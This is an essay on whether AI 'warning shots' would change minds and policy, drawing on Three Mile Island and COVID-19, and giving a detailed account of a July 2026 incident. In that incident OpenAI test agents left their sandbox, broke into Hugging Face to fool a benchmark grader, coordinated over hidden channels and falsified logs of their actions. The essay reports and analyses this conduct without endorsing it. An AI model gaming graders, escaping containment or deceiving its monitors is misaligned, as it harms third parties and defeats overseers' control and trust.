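The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, shows both an ignored near miss and a warning that worked. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve before it did serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the company did not send other plants new instructions. On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

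The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but it prompted a large response. A presidential commission reported within seven months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents. No American power reactor has melted down since, but that is only modest evidence that the reforms worked, because meltdowns were rare before the accident too. The lessons also faded at some plants. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a cavity most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid.

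Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and costs rose. People often say that the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in the country, and the regulator did not authorise construction of another new reactor until 2012. But the accident added to a decline that had already begun, so it is weak evidence that one accident can stop an industry that governments and investors want to expand.

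COVID-19 did far more harm, with an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and it is harder to say what governments learned. Biosecurity specialists had warned for years about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or infectious. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that such work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. They write that, as of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for it. They add that the issue may now be harder to address because it has become political.

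Their account supports their case against waiting for an AI disaster, and it focuses on one reform that mostly did not happen. Governments did make other changes. The United States built a national system for detecting viruses in wastewater, and in May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, though they left the terms for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to further negotiation. These measures look small beside the pandemic's losses. Countries have also done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, plan vaccine distribution or improve air filtering, all of which would be cheap compared with those losses.

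Three Mile Island and COVID-19 differ in ways that matter for AI. Investigators could establish what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island within months, and a single national regulator already had the power to order changes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident, so many people already had a story to explain it. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and no single body could regulate the world's laboratories. As Scott Alexander argued, the case for banning dangerous virology depends very little on the origin of this one pandemic, but public debate has still focused heavily on that origin.

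Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are poorly placed to learn from accidents. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and found that the capsule's pure-oxygen atmosphere had made the fire much worse. NASA changed its designs, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the Moon did so. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually can't trace the cause this precisely, and instead retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare. One reader of an essay on warning shots drew the opposite conclusion from plane crashes, arguing that incidents are useful mainly because they give engineers real failures to study, and that research done without them can only go so far. Both could be right if AI developers need incidents to learn from but currently learn too little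 from them.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. People in such a situation try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they all see calm faces.

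A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone in the room knows about the alarm and knows that the others know too, so nobody who acts on it risks seeming to overreact. Yudkowsky claimed that each piece of evidence that AGI was coming would be open to argument, so no event would make it socially safe for everyone to act at once.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why experts would not provide the alarm. People close to a technology can misjudge its arrival badly. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and the two of them flew two years later. Experts may also be more confident about distant dates than about specific limits. Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI specialists to name the *least* impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

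Grace replied that people often ignore alarms even in fires, and that concern can spread without an alarm if a few people are willing to speak early. The smoke experiment is consistent with this, because the students may not have stayed silent just to conform. Two companions staying calm is some evidence that the smoke is harmless, and a student who relied on that evidence was misled partly because the experimenters had told the companions to act calm.

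Whether concern can spread without an alarm may depend on a few people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with a crowd of 100. One person will act alone, another will act once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Everyone ends up acting. But if the person who was waiting for one other now waits for two, the first person acts alone and nobody follows. The two crowds would be hard to tell apart from a survey of their opinions. This supports Grace's emphasis on those who speak early, but it also means she could be right about how concern spreads and still be unable to predict whether it will.

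Events since 2017 fit neither view perfectly. Researchers and the public have become more worried about AI without any single event that everyone accepts as an alarm, much as Grace would expect. But people still argue about whether concern is warranted, and the companies that issue warnings keep building stronger systems.

### What a successful warning shot would need

The 2026 post on the forum LessWrong in favour of an immediate halt to more capable general AI gives a way to assess candidate events one by one. It defines success as an effective response and sets out eight conditions. The table applies them to one of the post's cases, a cyberattack in which AI helps disrupt a service such as power, water or fuel.

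| Condition | What it requires | An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Attackers have done this without AI, and AI agents reduce the skill they need |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | AI agents already carry out most of the work in some intrusions |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fuel queues do, but a short power cut may not |
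| Sudden | People experience it as a distinct moment | Attacks may instead become gradually worse |
| Unexpected | The audience had not fully predicted it | Experts and films have warned of such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was materially involved | The speed of the attack or a developer's records may reveal it |
| Causes backlash | People turn against further AI development | Companies can reply that defenders need better AI |
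| Response available | A policy is ready and has advocates | This depends on preparation before the attack |

Earlier cyberattacks show that public impact doesn't always match technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, to ransom. They never reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and the shortages led to panic buying and a response from the White House. Even a sophisticated AI-assisted attack would therefore make little impression unless it disrupted ordinary life.

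AI's role is easier to establish in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. Investigators of a breach at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 found clear signs of AI coding agents, including the speed at which the attackers changed their code. In 2025 Anthropic detected and partly disrupted an operation in which its Claude Code tool had done most of the work. A virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one, and the person who made it could have spread the work over several models and accounts, or used a model that no company monitors.

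Backlash is probably the hardest condition to meet. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. If a hostile state attacked a power grid during a wider crisis, people would mostly blame that state, and their governments might want stronger AI to respond. A pandemic would prompt similar calls for AI to help develop treatments and vaccines.

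This condition also depends on the creators' goals more than any other part of the framework does. They want to restrain AI development, so they count a large investment in cyberdefence as a failure. Someone who thinks better security is the right answer to AI-assisted attacks would count it as a success. Backlash doesn't matter to a person who is waiting to revise her beliefs.

Success may be more likely than a list of eight conditions makes it sound. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. But the conditions are related, since an attack that shocks people is also more likely to feel sudden. If they always held or failed together, the figure would be 80%. There may also be more than one incident. With five independent incidents, each with a 17% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about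 60%. That is probably too high, because every incident that people dismiss makes the next one more familiar.

### Why an expected warning may have little effect

An event has to surprise people to change their minds. People who warn about AI incidents make them less surprising, and so may weaken the effect of the events they hope others will notice. This matters little if the audience believed the warnings, because their views have already changed. It matters more if people heard the warnings often enough to find the event unremarkable but never took them seriously enough to reconsider their views.

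Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, people would sometimes argue that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, usually in contrived set-ups and only some of the time, and most people reacted with indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that by the time an escape attempt succeeds, people will be used to hearing about such attempts. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a contrived test is weaker evidence than the events people had in mind in 2010. But if someone decides in advance what would make them worry, the first event to meet that condition will probably be similarly ambiguous.

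A campaigner for an international pause on AI development argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive care patients, having concluded that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would blame a power failure and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the AI as the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some people might start a debate about end-of-life care. Her own warning came when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, which harmed nobody.

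Her scenario is invented, but the Three Mile Island accident suggests that people can learn in advance how to interpret an event without becoming confident that it will happen soon. Film-goers knew in general what a nuclear accident might look like, but few of them expected one in Pennsylvania that month.

Some sceptics do not expect even a very large disaster to change their minds much. A study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. Sceptics who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% said their estimate would rise to 1% if an evaluation group found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It would rise to only 0.25% after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. The deaths may have mattered less to them than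 the evaluation finding because they expected governments to react strongly to the deaths, making a later catastrophe less likely. If so, COVID-19 gives some reason to doubt that governments would react that way.

### Whether to wait for an incident

The best argument for planning around a warning shot is that governments usually act after something has gone wrong. A post on preparing for such events argues that after an incident, campaigners would be asking politicians to respond to a failure everyone has seen instead of a scenario. The post also gives reasons to expect incidents before a catastrophe. Companies replace their models often, so a model with its own goals might act on them early and clumsily because it expects to be replaced. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model might be skilled enough to try something dangerous but still misjudge what it needs to succeed.

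The post argues that because the response to a warning could easily be good or bad, there may be a lot to gain from deciding what to do before panic and commercial interests take over. As an example of how prepared plans get used, Yudkowsky and Soares point to some American officials who wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks gave them their opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government already wanted one.

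Others think no disaster is necessary. A writer who has followed the subject for more than 15 years reports that concern has grown throughout that time, and very fast since the start of 2026. He expects job losses, public statements and less harmful events, such as the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, to increase it further. He thinks comparisons with Chernobyl or 11 September are misleading because politicians could survive those disasters and respond afterwards, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Once they understand this, he thinks, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. He prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

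That comparison supports only half of his case. Governments did grasp the power of nuclear weapons early, and their main response was to build them. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament after the Second World War, but could not agree on the details. Leaders who become convinced that AI is extremely powerful may similarly decide that they must have it first. One of his readers raised another difficulty, which is that people tend to form beliefs emotionally and learn poorly from abstract predictions. The reader thought a warning needs to be vivid but not necessarily real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films and a video game.

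People may also react too strongly. A commenter who puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million expects the public to overreact to AI. He notes that people seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers, and this reaction could delay a technology that saves lives. His point about cars does not depend on his extreme estimate of the risk. A few vivid accidents could turn people against a useful and fairly safe kind of AI, while the systems that worry researchers most cause no visible harm and attract little attention.

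## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a benchmark. Many people had expected something like this, and within days many of them had publicly explained how much it had changed their minds.

### What happened

The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use known software flaws to break into a system. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' hacking ability, so it ran them without some of their usual safeguards. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a stronger research prototype that it has since deactivated. OpenAI later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the prototype did most of the damage. Most of the dates below come from that account. The alert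 of 27 June is in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a place not meant for messages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff decide the evaluation can continue |
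| 5–8 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system it cannot identify has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish their own |

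The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials but did not alter the public models. According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

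OpenAI first thought the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answers from cheating in another way. These agents believed the scoring program would also check *how* they had solved each task, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

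### What people had foreseen

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's admission, argues that the models' *ability* to do this should not have surprised anyone. Several independent tests had already found that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them into an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had built realistic imitations of a company network, and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over one of them. The institute estimated that the same attack would take human experts several working days.

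Epoch AI treats the models' decision to attack a real company as separate from their ability to do it. A person can be nearly certain that a model could carry out such an attack and still not expect one. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that models are capable of it, a 40% chance that a capable model would try it during a test, and a 50% chance that the developer would fail to stop it. The product of these is an 18% chance of an attack. When one happens, her belief about capability barely changes, but she learns much more about what models will try and how well developers contain them.

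The behaviour also had precedents. The AI Security Institute had once accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the system that ran the test. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recalls that in April Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had left a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. The post says the main surprise was that other people were surprised. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls the event a natural result of two "priced-in facts", that AI systems cheat on benchmarks and that they have become extremely good at hacking.

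In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this and did not know how to prevent it. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face also wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

Such statements are easier to make afterwards. One campaigner wrote that he barely had a gut reaction because the event was so easy to predict in general terms. When someone asked to see his prediction, he admitted that he hadn't made one. The questioner knew of only one person who had. Toner's account is more credible than most because she has spent years around the industry, but "an incident like this" could describe many events, and she gives no date or probability. Developers could have expected an escape eventually and still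 been surprised that one happened in July 2026.

Toner also pointed out that no American policy on advanced AI risks would have required either company to disclose the incident to the public or the government. The lack of reported incidents in the months before July is therefore less reassuring, since similar ones could have happened without anyone outside the companies hearing of them.

### Cowen, Alexander and Altman

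The economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible updates in *The optimal Bayesian update?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more. But an inferior Chinese AI model seemed to have done well in Hugging Face's defence, and as far as anyone could tell nobody was harmed, which were reasons to worry less. He called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained that few people were paying attention to the last two points.

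Alexander rejected both reassuring points in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He said the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had not defended anything. Hugging Face used it to analyse the records of the attack after commercial models refused to, and it did not identify the attacker. He seems right about GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face's security still deserves some credit. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke.

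Alexander replied to the third point that a mild first instance is weak evidence about later ones. If forecasters warn of a hurricane and the first cloud brings only light rain, people should conclude that the hurricane is real, not that it will be gentle. In terms of likelihood ratios, he is saying that the first case would probably be harmless whether or not AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a first escape would be harmless 80% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. Learning that nobody was hurt should lower her estimate only to about 18%.

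So Cowen's third point should shift beliefs in the direction he suggests, but probably only slightly. The hurricane comparison also depends on later escapes being worse. Sceptics dispute this, and they can take a little more comfort from a harmless escape than Alexander allows.

Alexander also wrote that he found it hard to "inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this". Yet he conceded that it had been "just barely" plausible that AI would never go rogue and try to hack people, and that the incident had ruled this out, which implies a small update. Someone who was already 90% sure that AI would do this at some point can raise her estimate of catastrophe by at most a ninth, just as with confirmation that AGI is coming.

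Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puzzled Alexander the most. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alexander thought that someone who had read the literature on AI risk should have fully expected such an incident, and he would have trusted Altman more if it hadn't affected him.

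Altman's remark fits the pattern that Carlsmith noticed in himself, but it is poor evidence that Altman's credence changed, since he didn't give a probability before or after. Alexander added that Altman might have seen an advantage in appearing concerned.

### Two readers of the same news

Some of the disagreement could remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a woman and a man each give a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She follows the published tests of new models, while he knows AI only from the chatbot he uses at work. Each considers whether, during the year, an AI company's model will break into another organisation's systems without instructions to do so. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives these results:

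| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an event if AI is seriously dangerous | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of such an event if it isn't | 75% | 5% |
| Overall chance of such an event | 78% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 6 |
| Credence in serious danger after the event | 23% | 60% |
| Credence if 2026 had passed without one | 9% | 16% |

His estimate triples and hers hardly changes, although they started at the same figure and read the same news. He isn't overreacting, given what he expected. If he had read about the earlier cases in spring, the July incident would have surprised him less, and he might have raised his 20% before it happened.

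If she is calm because she expected the incident, she also has to accept the last row of the table, where a quiet year cuts her estimate by more than half. Anyone who said in July that they had expected the incident can ask themselves whether they would have been much less worried by December if it hadn't happened. If not, they either expected it less firmly than they remember or thought it was almost equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

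### Poor containment or bad behaviour

Security specialists put much of the blame on OpenAI's weak precautions. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said the system had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it, not run amok. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely, though he also expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point. Recorded Future was more concerned about the lack of monitoring and preparation than about the models' skill.

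OpenAI's later findings support much of this. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI, a leading developer, had missed signs for weeks, so someone who blames its carelessness for the incident should expect more carelessness from developers in future, even if she learns little about the models' goals. A company can fix poor containment, but better isolation may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

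Carelessness also doesn't explain why the models tried to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals on the model's part. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that the models were just following instructions too eagerly. Its best guess is that they were trying to satisfy the grader. It cites an experiment on OpenAI models that had been through large-scale training on tasks but not yet safety training. Those models became more likely to side with the grader even when the user or developer wanted something else.

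Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, cautioned against a claim that many worried people were making, that the incident proved current alignment techniques (the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended) don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied alignment training to some of the models, in which case their misconduct wouldn't be evidence that the training fails. He didn't claim that alignment training would have prevented the attack, since publicly available models also cheat, but he feared that people who overclaimed would look foolish when more facts emerged. Alexander, who reprinted the warning, thought it useful but noted that it rested on a guess.

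In August, OpenAI reported that some of its training had rewarded agents for cheating, which may have made the prototype more inclined to cheat in the tests. It also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it gave them the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. That fits Shlegeris's caution, because the incident involved models without their usual protections. But the comparison tests those protections, not alignment training, so it doesn't answer his original question. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs very large numbers of agents.

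### What the investigators learned later

Those who had decided in July that the incident held no surprises had to reconsider in August. Three researchers from METR and Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, described five ways in which she had been badly wrong beforehand in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*:

- She had pictured a few agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them worked on the attack.
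- She had expected occasional notes. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.
- She had thought the agents wanted the answers, when most of those involved wanted to learn how to fool the scoring program.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.
- Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts she studied contained false entries.

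A reader can be right to stay calm about the headline and then become alarmed at the details. After the July news, the woman in the example was 23% confident that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose she would have expected organised cheating on this scale in 15% of such incidents if it is and in 5% if it isn't. Reading the August reports should then raise her confidence to about 47%. But she shouldn't count Cotra's five surprises as independent evidence, because the scale, the messages and the help for other agents all depended on the same communication channels.

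Some details were reassuring. A number of agents read the message board and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The agents falsified records to deceive the scoring program, but Cotra saw little sign that they were trying hard to hide from people. More worryingly, the agents may have copied one or more of OpenAI's models out of the company. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that this would be confirmed before 2027.

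Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far AI behaviour had moved, not estimating the probability of catastrophe. She also forecast that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She doubts that another warning this clear will come in time, because later agents could hide better. If she is right, seeing no visible incidents in 2027 would be less reassuring than it would have been in 2026.

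### What followed

Altman said OpenAI had paused training after the incident. In August the company specified that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI's forceful reaction had more than one cause.

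John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, questioned OpenAI's motives in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). He said that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. Alexander replied that a company would not invent an incident that made it pause training, though he acknowledged that this argument assumes Altman told the whole truth about the reason for the pause.

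On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

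Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the incident caused the letter. Axios traces the pressure for a slowdown to April, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, and to June, when Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. OpenAI helped with the letter's wording, and it may well have taken more than a week to prepare a text that rival companies could all accept. AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many signatories probably felt a general unease with several causes. The letter may have been coming anyway, and the incident may have persuaded some people to sign it.

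The letter made some worried forecasters more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had earlier given probabilities for several ways companies and governments might handle superintelligence, including an international agreement to slow down. He now shifted them toward the better ones. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's implied chance of human survival by less than ten percentage points. Alexander agreed with the change, so he too updated on the response a few days later, although he could not understand people who updated on the hack itself.

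Kokotajlo said that his new figures also reflected other evidence from the previous two months. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz said the letter made him more hopeful because it might do some good and because it showed that more people inside the companies supported such a step than he had realised. The second reason holds even if the letter achieves nothing. But the signatories are a selected group. He quotes a rough count that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, although senior people were much more likely to sign.

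Before the hack, Mowshowitz thought it was premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt until it had solved its problems, and that other companies should check whether they needed to do the same.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records, where it found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Meta reported an incident on 6 August. Digital Spirits considers Anthropic's cases less serious than OpenAI's. These reports are good evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company, but much weaker evidence that it became more common in August, since companies had only just started looking for it.

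Some officials responded directly to the incident. On 3 August, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. The incident's connection to legislation is less clear. Two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly, and two others released a new version of a broader bill with audits and incident reports. Alexander warned on 24 July that it might be too soon to credit the hack for any of this, and the broader bill's sponsors had been revising it for some time.

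CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* notes that California's legislature passed a bill on the independent verification of AI systems at about the time the investigators published their findings. A state senator had introduced the bill in 2025. According to a journalist quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*, reporters asked Altman after his meetings at the Capitol in late July whether the Hugging Face incident had come up, and he answered "not really".

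### Public opinion before and after

No clean comparison exists of public opinion just before and just after the incident, but there is a good baseline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's admission. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the spring, despite the alarming announcements of April and June. Opposition to having a data centre built nearby rose by 12 points over the same months.

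Annenberg could repeat those questions, but it could detect only a fairly large change. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between two surveys has a margin of about five. The share of people with a negative view would have to rise from 39% to about 44% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, the letter, the other companies' disclosures and ordinary news about jobs could also explain the rise.

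The polls published since July can't isolate the incident's effect on public opinion because they compare their results with surveys from a year or more earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Both changes could have happened mostly before July.

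Some evidence suggests that the story persuades people when it is told well. In late July and August, the research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most effective case for safety rules moved from present problems such as job losses, to the Hugging Face incident, and then to future catastrophes. But the participants heard about the incident as part of a prepared argument, so their reactions don't measure how many people had noticed the news, or changed their minds, on their own.

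## Ways to revise an estimate in advance

Most people who explained what the Hugging Face incident taught them did so only afterwards, when it was easy to misremember having expected it. People who write down beforehand what would change their minds, and by how much, will find it harder to get this wrong. They may also discover that their current estimate is wrong before anything has happened.

### A procedure and an example

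The procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim, its deadline and a present credence.
2. Choose a period, such as the next two years, and list events in it that would change the credence, including some that would lower it. Make each one specific enough for someone else to judge whether it has happened.
3. Combine the events into cases that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, including the one in which nothing on the list happens. Give each case a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
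4. For each case, write down the credence one would hold after it.
5. Multiply each probability by its credence, add up the results and compare the total with the credence from the first step.

By the averaging rule, the two figures should match.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. She picks two events that could happen by the end of 2028. It would alarm her if outside investigators confirmed that an AI system had secretly kept copies of itself running inside a company. It would reassure her if researchers passed a blind test in which one team trained hidden goals into AI models and another team had to find them at least nine times in ten.

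| By the end of 2028 | Probability | Her later credence | Probability × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret copies, test not passed | 20% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Secret copies, test passed | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| No secret copies, test passed | 25% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Neither event | 45% | 6% | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **13.7** |

Her answers imply 13.7%, more than twice the 6% she began with. The mistake could be in the probabilities, the reactions she imagined, or the 6%.

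She looks at the probabilities first. If she kept the 6% and all four later credences, she would have to put the chance of secret copies at about 2.5% instead of 30%, which she can't believe after the July incident.

Her reactions are more doubtful. An event with a 30% chance can raise a credence from 6% to at most 20%, but her two answers for secret copies average 33%. When she pictures the weeks after such a discovery more carefully, she realises she had left out the response. Governments would probably force companies to act, so she cuts her answers from 40% to 30% and from 20% to 15%. She had also copied her present 6% into the last row out of habit. Two years without secret copies should reassure her a little, so she changes it to 5%. The total is now just under 11%, still well above 6%.

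She can also check how strong she assumes the evidence is. Her revised table implies that secret copies have a 70% chance of being discovered by 2028 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 25% chance if it isn't. The 70% looks too high to her because the dangerous systems might not exist until the 2040s, and she thinks 50% is more reasonable. At 50%, the discovery would only double her odds of catastrophe.

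Weaker evidence limits how far apart her present and later credences can be, but doesn't by itself lower her estimate today. If she trusts the 6%, she should expect to reach only about 11% after the discovery. If she trusts the 25% average of her revised answers for secret copies, she should already be at 14%, because evidence that weak could not raise a lower estimate to 25%. She can't choose between them by arithmetic alone, because the choice depends on whether her later self would understand the danger better or only be rattled. She can also choose a figure in between, provided she changes the later credences to match. For example, she could be at 10% now, rising to 18% if investigators confirm secret copies by the end of 2028 and falling to 7% if they don't.

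### Finding questions that would change an expert's mind

The second step is hard because the events have to be both plausible and informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events by interviewing 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate considerably. These events usually formed a sequence of increasingly strong danger signs at three dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. After a quick screening, superforecasters and experts forecast a shortlist. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction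 if the answer was "yes".

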